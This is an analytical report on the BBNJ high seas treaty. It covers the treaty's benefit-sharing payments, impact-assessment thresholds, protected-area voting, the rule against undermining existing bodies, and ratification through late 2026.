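In 2014 the United States had asked whether a fish could count as a genetic resource. Under Article 10, it counts when someone uses its genes, but not when someone catches it for food. Rena Lee, the conference president, told Solano's panel that she had put the phrase "fish as a commodity" into her first draft to make delegates work out exactly what they wanted to exclude.

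### Half a contribution

The negotiators replaced the disputed payments from companies with a fixed payment from governments. Under Article 14, each developed party pays 50 per cent of its assessed contribution (its compulsory share of the treaty's budget) into a special fund each year, on top of the contribution itself. Developing countries' negotiators told Carbon Brief that they had sought at least 100 per cent.

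Suppose, for illustration, that the treaty's budget is $10 million a year and one developed party's share is 8 per cent. That party pays $800,000 towards the budget and another $400,000 into the fund, or $1.2 million in all. If developed parties together cover 70 per cent of the budget, the fund receives $3.5 million a year, against $7 million under the developing countries' proposal. Either sum is less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of running protected areas across 30 per cent of the high seas, which is more than $1 billion a year. The fund can also take other contributions.

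The payments depend on the size of the budget, not on how much anyone earns from marine genes, so a smaller budget means a smaller fund. In the example, each extra $1 million of budget would bring the fund $350,000 but raise developing parties' own contributions by $300,000.

Developing countries had good reason to accept a fixed payment. Jaspars cited an estimate that the world market in marine biotechnology would reach about $12 billion by 2025, but noted that nobody had specific data on the share from beyond national waters. According to Bodansky, most research had used organisms from national waters, and the patents generally involved species found both inside and outside them. A share of profits might therefore have produced nothing for decades, whereas the fixed payment starts early. The parties can spend it only on conservation and sustainable use.

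Developed states benefited because royalties were put off. The COP may later replace the fixed payment with royalties, tiered fees or payments at set stages of a product's development. That decision requires a three-quarters majority, and any party may then opt out for up to four years. If all 89 parties counted in May 2026 voted, 23 votes against would block the change, so the interim formula could last a long time.

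Companies may also keep their patents. States disagreed about whether the treaty should protect or override intellectual property, so the negotiators left the subject out. Bodansky finds three provisions that arguably protect existing rights anyway. The not-undermine rule in Article 5 presumably extends to patent treaties and the bodies that administer them. Article 43 requires due regard for the rights of marine technology holders, and Article 51 protects confidential information. A company that sells an enzyme from a Lost City microbe therefore faces public notices and rules on depositing samples and data, but it owes no one a share of its sales.

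### When a government must assess the risk

Article 206 of UNCLOS requires states to assess an activity when they have reasonable grounds to believe that it may cause "substantial pollution of or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment". The United States and others wanted to keep this threshold. Pacific and Caribbean island states wanted the much lower one used in Antarctica, which requires an assessment whenever the effects are likely to be more than "minor or transitory". In March 2022 delegates agreed to work from a proposal that combined thresholds in tiers.

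Article 30 uses both thresholds. If an activity may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or if its effects are unknown or poorly understood, the government responsible must screen it with a short study of its technology, duration, location and possible effects. If the screening shows that the activity meets the UNCLOS threshold, the government must ensure a full assessment that covers the site's existing condition, alternatives to the project and a plan for managing any damage.

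The other dispute was over who decides. Developing countries mostly wanted international review or even an international decision, while Russia and most developed countries insisted on national control. Negotiators settled on national control, and Lee announced immediately after the agreement in March 2023 that assessments would be "state-led". In exchange, governments must publish their screenings, drafts and final reports, and consider comments from other states and from the treaty's Scientific and Technical Body, a committee of experts.

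Marine carbon removal aims to make the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide. *Pollution or protection?* (Boettcher and Kim, 2026) describes one approach in which operators add ground limestone or olivine, a mineral that reacts with seawater and binds the gas. Suppose a company wants to run a trial by spreading olivine from a ship on the high seas for two months, and the ship's flag state is a party to the BBNJ Agreement.

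The trial would almost certainly need screening, even if it were small, because its effects on marine life are poorly understood. If the government concludes from the screening that the harm would fall below the UNCLOS threshold, it must publish that conclusion with its reasons, and other parties then have 40 days to register their views. The expert body may recommend a different course. The government must consider the objections, but it can keep to its conclusion and let the trial go ahead. One expert told Carbon Brief it was "scary" that a country could decide in this way that it had nothing to assess.

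For a larger trial, with thousands of tonnes of mineral, the government would have to study the water and plankton beforehand, consider alternatives such as a smaller release, and publish a draft assessment for comment. Under Article 34 it may authorise the trial only after making "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the trial can go ahead without significant harm. It must then monitor the effects and review its decision if serious damage appears that was not foreseen in the assessment.

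A government could also dispute whether carbon removal counts as pollution. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution and that states may have to repair damage from climate change. Boettcher and Kim argue that supporters could read this as a reason to permit carbon removal. Opponents could point to UNCLOS's ban on turning one type of pollution into another. The threshold also covers "harmful changes", and intentions should not affect it. But a government that regards a trial as a remedy may judge those changes more leniently.

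The company's government might avoid the BBNJ procedure. Under Article 29, a party need not screen or assess an activity that has already had an equivalent assessment under another agreement or body, and the party itself judges whether the assessment is equivalent. The obvious candidate is the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea. A 2013 amendment would prohibit large-scale ocean fertilisation and guide the regulation of other carbon-removal methods, but it has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it. A government that had followed the amendment voluntarily could argue that its assessment was equivalent, though others could reply that rules not yet in force do not count. Even if the exemption applied, the government would have to publish the assessment and ensure monitoring.

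If the company moved the trial inside its own country's 200-mile zone, the government would still have to ensure an impact assessment if the olivine might cause serious harm on the high seas. Article 28 would let it use its national procedure, provided it published the reports.

If the trial caused damage, the BBNJ Agreement would offer little help with compensation. A speaker on the BIICL panel acknowledged that the agreement lacks the liability rules found in some other environmental treaties, so claims would depend on the general law of state responsibility. It is still uncertain who could bring such a claim for damage to the high seas.

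### Training, equipment and the special fund

Developing countries wanted binding duties on training and technology, with verbs such as "shall" and "ensure", while developed countries preferred "promote". Under Article 42, parties "shall ensure" capacity-building, which includes training, data-sharing and stronger institutions, but need only "cooperate to achieve" the transfer of marine technology.

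The stronger verb commits parties to less than it appears to, because they owe resources only "within their capabilities". This duty falls on all parties, whereas in most environmental treaties it falls on developed ones alone. Technology transfers are to take place on "fair and most favourable terms", as developing countries had asked. But the terms must also be "mutually agreed", as the United States and other developed countries preferred, so an owner who dislikes them can decline.

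Even so, delegates finished this part of the package first at the last session, partly because hardly anyone disputed the need. Ismail Zahir, an adviser to Samoa's government, told Carbon Brief that when foreign research ships worked from Pacific ports, his region normally got one observer aboard at best. The fixed payment under Article 14 also helped, since it guaranteed developing countries a source of money and made the wording on finance less important.

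The money will come through three channels under Article 52: a trust fund to help delegates from developing countries attend meetings, the new special fund, and the Global Environment Facility, an existing international fund for environmental projects. The COP must set a fundraising goal through 2030 for the special fund, and the parties have not yet adopted the financial rules. Sharifah Nora, a Malaysian researcher, told Carbon Brief that developing countries would face definite costs for screening, assessments and annual contributions in return for benefits that the text left "vague and inadequate". A roster of experts to help governments with assessments addresses only part of her objection.

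### How the compromises worked

The negotiators used five main devices, and each has a different effect on the dispute it was meant to end.

| Device | Where the negotiators used it | What happens to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference | Half of a contribution, between nothing and 100 per cent; a low threshold for screening and a high one for full assessment | It largely ends, although the COP can replace the payment |
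| Publicity instead of permission | Notice before collecting genetic material; published screenings and assessments | States keep control but must explain their decisions |
| Listing both positions | Common heritage and freedom of research; the "precautionary principle or precautionary approach"; favourable and mutually agreed terms | It passes to whoever later interprets the text |
| Deferring to the COP | Royalties, detailed assessment standards, the fund's target | It returns under different voting rules |
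| Saying nothing | Intellectual property, the definition of sequence data | Existing law and practice continue |

Silence and double listing favour states that already have ships and laboratories, because they can carry on as before while the treaty's meaning stays unsettled. Deferral gives developing countries a better chance. They could not impose royalties at a conference that worked by consensus, but no single opponent can veto a vote in the COP. The three-quarters requirement and the right to opt out limit that advantage.

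Bodansky considers the praise for the negotiation well deserved but calls the treaty's significance "more uncertain". His first judgement is well supported. Common heritage rules for seabed mining had helped to keep industrialised states out of UNCLOS for years. Similar rules for genetic resources could have kept out the patent-holding countries whose money the fund needs, while a text that rejected the principle might have lost the G77. Keeping both groups probably required an ambiguous text. Ambiguity was not enough on its own, since the biodiversity convention's 2022 decision on sequence data also helped move the talks forward. Mendenhall, Tiller and Nyman, in *The ship has reached the shore* (2023), call the treaty "a remarkable achievement" but find its outcome complicated to explain.

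Bodansky's doubt about significance applies most to common heritage, because developing countries won the phrase but no rule depends on it. The payments are small but compulsory. The assessment duties are more substantial than either, because a party must carry them out without waiting for a vote on royalties or a ruling on principle. Their weakness is that each government judges its own projects, and publicity restrains only governments that mind criticism. He was writing in March 2024, before the treaty bound anyone. A clearer test will come when a party publishes a screening that finds no need for a full assessment and the expert body disagrees.

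## Protected areas and the rule against undermining existing bodies

The European Union had sought a global forum for protecting high-seas sites since 2006, and Part III of the BBNJ Agreement creates one. The COP can set up marine protected areas and other "area-based management tools", which restrict one or more activities within a mapped area. But other bodies already regulate many of those activities, and the treaty leaves most of these bodies in charge.

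### From a proposal to a vote

In 2003, each threat to Lost City, an Atlantic vent field, was the responsibility of a different body or of none. If several parties wanted to protect the site under the treaty, they would submit a proposal under Article 19 with its boundaries and condition, the activities that affect it, their conservation aims and a draft management plan. They would have to show that the site meets criteria annexed to the treaty. These include vulnerability to climate change and cumulative impacts, which Bodansky describes as particularly important to environmental groups.

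The secretariat publishes the proposal, and the Scientific and Technical Body checks that it is complete. Consultation follows with governments, existing bodies, scientists, Indigenous Peoples and others with an interest. For Lost City, the Seabed Authority would presumably comment extensively, because Poland's exploration contract covers the vents. The proposers revise the text or answer the main comments they have not accepted. The Scientific and Technical Body then assesses the proposal and sends its recommendation to the COP.

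The parties must first try to reach consensus on a protected area. If they fail, Article 23 provides for two votes. With 100 parties present and voting, 67 must agree that all efforts to reach consensus are exhausted, and 75 must then vote for the area, so 26 can block it. Blocking the first vote takes 34, but some governments that like the proposal may be unwilling to abandon consensus, so an area with 75 supporters could in principle fail at that stage. In usual UN practice, abstentions do not count as votes. If 20 of the 100 abstained, 60 votes would be enough to adopt the area and 21 to block it.

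These numbers make a small blocking group unlikely. *The Prospects of the High Seas Treaty* (Scott and Liu, 2025), an article on fleets that fish far from home, cites a finding that 14 countries did 90 per cent of high-seas fishing in 2018. Even if all 14 belonged to the treaty and voted together, they would need a dozen more countries to block a decision. CCAMLR, the Antarctic commission, works by consensus, so one country can block a decision there.

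A party that loses the vote can still avoid being bound by objecting in writing within 120 days of the meeting, after which the decision takes effect. Bodansky traces the idea to Japan and describes it as a concession made in exchange for deciding by a three-quarters vote. The treaty allows only three grounds for objection: that the decision conflicts with the BBNJ Agreement or with the party's rights and duties under UNCLOS, that it unjustifiably discriminates against the party, or that the party cannot practicably comply despite all reasonable efforts. The objection lapses after three years unless the party renews it.

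The objector must also adopt alternative measures of equivalent effect, as far as practicable, and must not undermine the decision. Members of OSPAR, the North-East Atlantic commission, can decline a decision without meeting such conditions. But the BBNJ rule exempts actions that are "essential" to the objector's rights and duties under UNCLOS. Fishing on the high seas is one of those rights, so a fishing state could try to use the exemption to keep its trawlers in a closed area. How much the duty to act equivalently constrains objectors will depend on how strictly the parties read "essential".

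Article 18 also keeps the COP from deciding on certain proposals that involve disputed waters, so a proposal may fail before anyone votes. During the preparations for the first COP, delegates argued over a procedural rule for applying the article. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, many opposed the rule because they thought it went further than Article 18 and would undermine the treaty. Others said it only put the article into practice. The rule was still under reservation when the last preparatory session closed in April 2026. A broad version would matter more than the voting threshold, because the COP could not adopt a blocked proposal even with a three-quarters majority.

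Article 24 provides a faster procedure for emergencies. The COP may adopt temporary measures when a natural event or a human-caused disaster threatens serious or irreversible harm that existing bodies cannot deal with in time. Since the COP will probably meet once a year at most, governments have to settle how it could act between meetings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) records wide support for allowing a virtual meeting, with the relevant information sent out at least 30 days beforehand. One delegate wanted the parties to consider an extraordinary in-person meeting first, but observers replied that it might come too late.

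### What the parties can only recommend

Under Article 22, the COP can establish a protected area by decision and adopt measures compatible with those of existing bodies. If a proposed measure falls within another body's competence, the COP may only make recommendations. It can therefore set an area's boundary and approve its management plan without having power over every activity the plan covers.

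At Lost City, the division would probably look like this.

| Activity | Existing regulator | What the COP could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom trawling | Regional committees of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which could only advise when IUCN reviewed them in 2008 | Probably ban it for parties' ships |
| Tuna fishing | The Atlantic tuna commission | Recommend limits |
| Mining | The International Seabed Authority | Recommend that the Authority refuse or restrict it |
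| Discharges from ships | The International Maritime Organization | Recommend stricter rules |
| Collecting microbes | None | Probably set rules for the site |

The trawling entry is uncertain because a fishing state could argue that a committee with only advisory powers still has competence. If that argument failed, the treaty would close the fishing gap at Lost City for ships of its parties. It would not close the mining gap. The Authority ignored the site's scientific listing when it approved Poland's contract, and it could lawfully reject a COP recommendation too, but it would have to do so in public and against the stated view of at least three-quarters of the parties voting.

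Protecting a seamount in waters managed by NAFO, the north-west Atlantic fisheries body, would be harder because NAFO already has binding powers over fishing there. The COP could designate the seamount as a protected area, but only NAFO could close it to trawlers. Bodansky explains that, even under the new treaty, a state must go to the International Maritime Organization for a shipping rule and to the Seabed Authority to close part of the seabed.

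The COP's recommendations do create some pressure, because each party is generally obliged to promote the recommended measures in the bodies to which it belongs. The effect depends on who else belongs to those bodies. In CCAMLR, China would have this duty as a party to the BBNJ Agreement. Russia said in 2023 that it was not considering joining the agreement, and as long as it stays out, it can keep blocking Antarctic reserves without breaching the treaty.

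The COP can also set up a process to recognise protected areas that regional bodies have already created, such as OSPAR's. Recognition would give those areas standing among parties far from the region, though it would not extend OSPAR's powers to fishing. Bodansky notes that the treaty aims for a network of protected areas but has no explicit process for building one. The network will depend on which sites governments propose.

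### Fifty-two organisations in the room

The treaty does not list the bodies that the not-undermine rule protects. Langlet and Vadrot (2022), in *Not ‘undermining’ who?*, counted the international organisations that figured in the negotiations. They explain their method in *IOs in the BBNJ Regime Complex* (2023). Researchers took near-verbatim notes on the conference sessions, in New York or from the UN webcast, then searched the notes, drafts and participant lists by computer. They counted an organisation if a state referred to it, a draft named it, or it spoke or sent representatives.

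They found 52 bodies. Thirty-two had sent representatives, and 15 had made statements. States had named 38 of them in connection with 39 provisions, but the draft of May 2022 named only ten. States referred most often to the Convention on Biological Diversity (266 times), followed by the Seabed Authority (119) and UNESCO's ocean science commission (114).

The fisheries bodies at the centre of the dispute hardly appear in the study's data. States named nine regional fisheries organisations eight times in total, and CCAMLR six times. Delegates probably spoke of fisheries bodies as a group, which a search for names would miss. The counts are therefore a better guide to which organisations delegates saw as models or partners than to which ones the rule most affects. They also stop in November 2022, before the final session.

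The organisations had their own interests. FAO officials warned most often that a new treaty might undermine or duplicate existing arrangements, especially on fishing and protected areas. The International Maritime Organization and the Convention on Biological Diversity each promoted its own scheme for identifying sites that need protection. Langlet and Vadrot thought the organisations were seeking a formal role in choosing and managing high-seas reserves.

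One delegate told the conference, "we need to be aware that we are creating a regime complex". Political scientists use the term for several overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge. This can work well if the institutions share information and divide the labour. It also allows forum shopping, in which a state chooses whichever institution has the most convenient rules. Langlet and Vadrot worried that a broad not-undermine rule, applied to a list this long, would leave the new treaty with a small and fragmented mandate.

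### Effectiveness or competence

The negotiators did not say what it means to undermine another body. Suppose a fisheries body has closed half of a chain of seamounts to trawling. If the rule protects the body's effectiveness, the COP could close the other half, because a larger closure does not weaken the first. It could not do so if its decision damaged the body's work, for example by driving the trawlers onto a stock the body was trying to rebuild. If the rule protects the body's exclusive competence, the COP could not close any of the seamounts to fishing, even if the closure fitted well with the body's own measures.

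China favoured the second reading. Scott and Liu report that it opposed the COP directly creating protected areas where another competent body exists, even if that body has done nothing to protect the site. Greenpeace replied that if the treaty could not duplicate any existing body's competence, "there would be little left" for it to do. Langlet and Vadrot suggested replacing the phrase with a promise not to undermine the effectiveness of other bodies' measures. According to Bodansky, the conference adopted neither of the proposals that would have settled the question.

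The general rule in Article 5 is therefore ambiguous, but the article on protected areas is less so. Article 22 requires the COP to "respect the competences of, and not undermine" existing bodies. Bodansky concludes from this and similar provisions that "the status quo largely prevailed". Other parts of the text can support either side. The COP may not undermine the *effectiveness* of coastal states' measures in their own waters, and an objecting party may not undermine the *effectiveness* of a COP decision. A lawyer for a fishing state could argue that the negotiators wrote "effectiveness" where they meant it, while the other side could answer that these provisions show what "undermine" normally means, and that the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement uses the word in the same way.

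Even on the narrow reading, someone must decide what a body's competence is. A tuna commission manages tuna and a few related species, while thousands of other fish species live in the same waters. Scott and Liu cite an estimate that in 2019 about 95 per cent of the variety of fish life beyond national waters had no effective governance. If competence means what a body actually manages, the COP could act on much of that life. If it means everything a body's founding treaty allows it to manage, the COP would often have to leave species to a body that does not regulate them.

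A court is unlikely to settle the meaning of the rule against undermining existing bodies quickly. Article 47 lets the COP ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea whether a proposal conforms to the treaty, but not on matters within other bodies' competence, which are the matters in dispute. One party could bring a case against another, but the treaty leaves disputes under an existing body's own rules to that body's procedures. In the early years, the parties will mostly settle it themselves through their decisions.

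Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible interpretation and strategic interaction of the “not undermine” clause*, used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, to study how the COP, potential parties and courts might interpret the rule. They advise the COP to apply it cautiously at first, so that more states join, and to define it more precisely once membership is stable. They also find that leadership by key countries matters more than adding members. Early caution could defeat its purpose, because under the law of treaties the parties' agreed practice helps to determine what a treaty means. If the COP defers to fisheries bodies in every case in its first years, fishing states could later cite that record as evidence that the treaty requires it to.

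### The case that fishing states kept their freedom

Fishing was the threat that most worried delegates in 2006, yet the treaty mentions fish only twice, both times to exclude ordinary fishing from the rules on genetic resources. Scott and Liu argue that the states with the biggest distant-water fleets were largely responsible for this outcome. When the Preparatory Committee first met in 2016, Japan, Iceland and Russia opposed including fisheries, while the African Group, Norway, New Zealand and the United States were among those in favour.

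China had the largest distant-water fleet to protect. Its government counted 2,551 vessels in 2022, and outside estimates run as high as 17,000. In the Preparatory Committee, China and Japan sought to keep commercially caught fish out of the treaty's explicit provisions. China had taken a very different view in the negotiations that led to UNCLOS, proposing in 1973 a single international fishery organisation that would work through regional committees.

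Scott and Liu then consider ways the treaty might still restrain these fleets and find a weakness in each. A fishing state can object to a protected area, and it decides for itself whether an assessed activity may go ahead. The COP can promote cooperation among fisheries bodies, but the not-undermine rule limits what it can require of them. On assessments, Scott and Liu point to the Antarctic, where major projects undergo international scrutiny but governments make the final decision. None of the first 19 such evaluations appeared to lead to a substantial change in the project. They conclude that the treaty could greatly reduce the damage from distant-water fishing only if the main fishing states became newly determined to reduce it.

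This reading of the text is persuasive, and it explains the wording of Article 22 better than Russia's complaint that the treaty makes fisheries bodies subordinate. But Scott and Liu set a demanding test by asking whether the treaty guarantees timely, direct and far-reaching effects on fishing. It is hard to imagine the fishing states accepting such guarantees at a conference that worked by consensus. The treaty does not exclude fisheries by name, so the COP can restrict fishing wherever no other body has competence. Scott and Liu also say little about the tradeoff between a treaty's strength and its membership. A treaty with direct power over fishing might have kept China, and so its ships, out altogether.

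### The case for many centres

Some supporters of a strong treaty did not want a single global regulator either. Gjerde and Yadav (2021), in *Polycentricity and Regional Ocean Governance*, drew on the work of the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom on polycentric systems, in which several independent centres make decisions about the same problem and take account of one another. This approach has practical advantages at sea, because a regional body knows its own ecosystem, different regions can try different methods, and another institution can step in if one fails.

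These benefits depend on conditions that the high seas did not meet. Independent bodies work as a system only if they share general rules and have ways to cooperate and resolve conflicts. Gjerde and Yadav found both missing, and judged five of seven conditions for a well-functioning system to be weak or absent. Of the 20 ocean regions in an earlier study they cite, only the Arctic and the Pacific Islands met the study's criteria. They also concede that nobody has shown that polycentric systems generally perform better.

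Gjerde and Yadav proposed combining a strong COP with stronger regional bodies. Both had a stake in the outcome, since Gjerde worked for the IUCN and Yadav for Vanuatu's mission to the UN. Their seven suggestions included common goals, ways of resolving conflicts, joint assessments of whole ecosystems, and training. The final treaty meets some of these by providing shared principles, a global COP with an expert body, and money for training. But broad assessments of plans and policies are optional, and the text gives no one the job of settling the conflict if, say, the Seabed Authority approves mining inside a protected area.

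The rule on competence also weakens the best argument for having many centres of governance, which is that a second institution can act when the first is deadlocked. The COP cannot do this where it may only make recommendations, as with CCAMLR's stalled reserves. Gjerde and Yadav saw part of the danger during the talks, when some states and industries treated any attempt to strengthen or influence an existing body as undermining it.

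Cooperation may still improve through ordinary administrative work. IDDRI (2026) points out that governments gave limited attention to arrangements for working with existing bodies while negotiating the treaty. In 2026 the Preparatory Commission approved a document on such cooperation for the COP to consider.

### What happened after the Fish Stocks Agreement

Bodansky offers the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement as a hopeful precedent. It could not impose its standards on existing fisheries bodies, but those bodies largely adopted the standards over time. Its parties had to strengthen the bodies they belonged to and press them for more cautious catch limits, greater openness and attention to species that fishers do not target. The BBNJ Agreement relies on a similar method. Under Article 8, parties must "endeavour to promote" its objectives when they take part in decisions elsewhere.

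Gjerde and Yadav are more critical, calling the Fish Stocks Agreement only partly successful in improving the bodies' performance, in part because nobody held the bodies accountable at the global level and they took little account of interests other than fishing. The two judgements are compatible, because Bodansky describes the standards the bodies adopted, while Gjerde and Yadav assess the results. Standards and results can differ widely. NAFO, for example, let exploratory trawling continue for eight years on seamounts it had declared closed.

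The state of fish stocks does not settle the matter. Scott and Liu cite an FAO estimate that 85 per cent of the world's marine stocks were fully exploited, overexploited or depleted in 2010, and add that the situation has worsened. But the figure includes stocks in national waters, and "fully exploited" means fished at about the sustainable limit, not beyond it. The figure also does not show what would have happened without the 1995 agreement.

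The precedent may also make the new treaty's chances look better than they are. The Fish Stocks Agreement gave fisheries bodies protection against free riders in return for higher standards. Under its Article 8, a party's ships may fish a regulated stock only if their state joins the relevant body or agrees to apply its rules. The BBNJ Agreement offers these bodies no comparable protection. A recommendation from the COP to close a fishing ground would bring mostly costs to the states that fish there.

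The BBNJ Agreement has one advantage over the Fish Stocks Agreement because it has a permanent COP that can take decisions. The parties can publicly ask at every meeting why a fisheries body has not acted on a recommendation. They must also assess the treaty's adequacy and effectiveness at regular intervals, beginning by January 2031.

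## Ratification and the preparations for the first conference, 2023–2026

The BBNJ Agreement opened for signature in New York on 20 September 2023, and 60 governments had deposited their ratifications with the UN within two years. Accounts differ on whether this was slow or remarkably fast. If it was slow, a later treaty could save years by speeding up ratification; otherwise, the savings would have to come from an earlier stage.

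### From Palau to a hundred parties

Palau ratified first, on 22 January 2024. The United Nations treaty record lists 15 parties by the end of that year, 11 of them small island developing states. Six more had joined by 19 March 2025, including Spain, France and South Korea, and the total then stayed at 21 for two months. Between 22 May and 10 June it rose to 51. The European Union and six of its members joined on 28 May, and 18 governments joined on 9 June, during the UN Ocean Conference in Nice.

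Smaller groups of states ratified when leaders gathered for the General Assembly, including five states over three days in September 2024 and seven over three days in September 2026. A summit gives governments a deadline for completing the paperwork and public attention when they ratify.

Morocco and Sierra Leone took the number of ratifications past 60 on 19 September 2025, which started the 120-day wait before the treaty entered into force. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025) counted 75 parties by October. By 17 January 2026, when the treaty entered into force, 84 states had deposited their ratifications, counting back from the 88 that Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported at the start of April. The treaty did not yet bind all 84, because a state that ratifies after the 60th is bound 30 days after its deposit.

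The High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) dates the hundredth ratification to 23 September 2026. Lebanon ratified the next day. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026), Nigeria deposited its instrument of ratification on 24 November, bringing the total to at least 102.

### Which maritime powers have joined

South Korea, Canada and Japan, three of the five governments that still doubted the need for a treaty in 2015, are now parties. South Korea ratified in March 2025 and Canada in September 2026. The High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* shows that Japan, China, Brazil and Iceland joined shortly before the treaty took effect. China's membership matters most for fishing, because it has the largest distant-water fleet. Australia, Germany, Indonesia, Norway and the United Kingdom are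 also parties.

The United States signed the treaty on the first day it was open for signature but has not ratified it. It has never joined UNCLOS either, and ratifying a treaty normally requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Russia did not sign, and it said at the preparatory talks in 2026 that it would dissociate itself from their results if it were taking part in the decisions.

States can join the BBNJ Agreement without being party to UNCLOS. Türkiye, which is not a party to UNCLOS, ratified the agreement on 16 January 2026 and declared that doing so did not change its status in relation to UNCLOS, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. It relied on a clause in Article 5 that protects states outside UNCLOS, the safeguard Venezuela had asked for in 2015.

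### What holds governments back

Barbados signed and ratified on the same day. France ratified sixteen months after signing. Reluctance explains only part of the delay, because Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom had all wanted a treaty and signed it on the first day, yet took about three years to ratify it.

Early in 2025, when the treaty had 21 parties, the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington expected the slow ratifiers to include fishing and industrial powers worried about costs, landlocked states with little at stake, and governments waiting for an ally such as the United States. This forecast has been only partly right. China and Japan joined within a year. Among landlocked states, Malawi had already joined as the eighteenth party, and Austria, Serbia and Zimbabwe followed in 2026. The United States fits the description of a power with doubts about regulation, but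 few of its allies seem to have waited for it.

Domestic law is a more general obstacle. A government that joins must be able to require its laboratories to report on samples and its companies to undergo impact assessments, and many need new legislation to do so. Ardron, Kachelriess and colleagues (2025) argue in *Considerations concerning state ratification of the BBNJ Agreement* that most states cannot pass all of this legislation before ratifying, because many of the rules on genetic resources are still unclear. They expect governments to ratify first and add the remaining laws gradually.

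Namibia, by contrast, is waiting. In June 2026 a fisheries ministry official said the country would join only once it could carry out the treaty's provisions, according to allAfrica's *Namibia Holds Back On High Seas Treaty* (2026). This is a responsible way to treat a legal obligation, and it keeps Namibia from being in breach from the start. But the parties will write many of the missing rules, so a state that waits for those rules to become clear will have no vote on them.

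Administrative steps can cause delay even after the political decision. Nigeria signed the treaty in May 2024. Its president signed the instrument of ratification on 20 October 2026, and the document took five more weeks to reach the UN.

South Africa may miss the opening vote at the first COP, which begins on 11 January 2027. Its environment minister signed the treaty in Nice in June 2025 and urged other governments to ratify quickly, then lost the post some months later. By late November 2026 the country had still not ratified. The treaty takes effect for a state 30 days after it deposits its ratification, so allAfrica's *SA Risks Being Benched As World Decides Who Controls the High Seas* (2026) gives 12 December as the last day to deposit in time to vote at the opening.

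A state that missed the deadline could still vote on part of the agenda. If it deposited its ratification on 18 December, for example, it would become a party on 17 January, halfway through the two-week meeting. Without ratification, South Africa could attend only as an observer. The Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) warns that early procedural decisions tend to last. Its example is the World Trade Organization, where a few large economies negotiated key texts among themselves and African ministers protested in 1999. Those ministers represented members that others had shut out, whereas South Africa would lack a vote because of its own delay, but the rules would be just as hard to change afterwards.

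### The conditions attached

Many governments used the opt-out for genetic samples and sequence data collected before the treaty bound them. Belgium, Denmark, France and the United Kingdom did so, as did the European Union, Finland, Austria, Canada and Australia. Druel and colleagues had listed the first four among the ten leading holders of marine gene patents.

Laboratories in these countries can therefore go on using older material without reporting it under the treaty, so the treaty's coverage of existing collections will apply mainly in countries with fewer such laboratories. Without the opt-out, the countries that used it probably would not have joined, because tracing samples taken decades ago would have been expensive and often impossible.

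Other declarations concern the rule against undermining existing bodies. Australia and the United Kingdom each noted that the Antarctic Treaty system provides a comprehensive framework for the Antarctic. Chile named the Antarctic conservation convention, a South Pacific fisheries body, the Seabed Authority and the International Maritime Organization among the regimes that the treaty must in no way undermine. These statements do not change the parties' obligations, but they suggest that some governments with a strong interest in conservation would still resist a COP decision on the Southern Ocean, where proposals for reserves have been stalled for a decade.

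### Was ratification slow?

The treaty was adopted in June 2023, opened for signature three months later, and entered into force just under 28 months after that. Ackerson, in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, describes a "nearly three-year ratification process", which counts from adoption and rounds up from 31 months. University of Oxford (2026) calls the treaty's political momentum "extraordinarily rapid".

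Oxford's description fits the averages better. IDDRI cites Blasiak and Jouffray (2024), who found that recent multilateral environmental agreements took four years on average to go from signature to entry into force, and that ocean agreements took twice as long. The BBNJ Agreement took a little over half as long as the general average and less than a third as long as the ocean average. These averages also leave out treaties that never entered into force, so they make ratification look quicker than it usually is.

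Individual treaties differ in how many ratifications they require, which affects the comparison.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opening for signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS | 60 | December 1982 to November 1994, almost 12 years |
| Fish Stocks Agreement | 30 | December 1995 to December 2001, 6 years |
| Nagoya Protocol | 50 | February 2011 to October 2014, nearly 4 years |
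| Central Arctic fisheries agreement | All 10 signatories | October 2018 to June 2021, 2 years 9 months |
| BBNJ Agreement | 60 | September 2023 to January 2026, 2 years 4 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 55, with 55 per cent of global emissions | April to November 2016, under 7 months |

UNCLOS is the closest match to the BBNJ Agreement because it also needed 60 ratifications. It took eleven years to reach that number, compared with two for the BBNJ Agreement. The dispute over seabed mining helped to delay UNCLOS, while the BBNJ negotiators had left the question with the most money at stake, royalties on genetic resources, to a later vote. UNCLOS also required a one-year wait after the sixtieth ratification, three times as long as the new treaty's.

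The Paris Agreement, which UNSW (2025) gives as an example of rapid ratification, was much faster. Each government sets its own emissions target under the agreement, so joining required less new law in many countries. It is the exception in the table, and almost every environmental treaty, including the BBNJ Agreement, would look slow if compared with it alone.

Because ratification by any 60 states was enough, the treaty could have entered into force long before it bound any major state. But France, Spain, South Korea and Norway were among the early parties, and China and Japan had joined by the time it took effect. Requiring ratification by China and Japan would have delayed entry into force by only a few months, while requiring it from the United States or Russia would have prevented entry into force so far.

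Measures adopted under the Antarctic Treaty take effect only when all the states with decision-making rights have approved them, which can take decades. *Measuring the performance of Antarctic Treaty decision‐making* found that by 1983 some measures were taking up to 21 years to take effect, and that a 1989 recommendation on environmental monitoring entered into force in 2019.

### In force but not yet working

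Since 17 January 2026 the parties have had to screen risky projects and ensure that research expeditions give notice of what they plan to collect. But on that date the treaty had no permanent secretariat, no Scientific and Technical Body to review assessments, no working fund and no finished platform for the notices. The UN's law of the sea office acts as secretariat until the parties create one.

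The General Assembly did not set up the Preparatory Commission to design these institutions until April 2024, ten months after the treaty was adopted. The Commission met for three days that June to organise itself and held its first working session in April 2025, when 21 parties had ratified. Two more sessions followed, in August 2025 and March–April 2026, for a total of about 30 meeting days.

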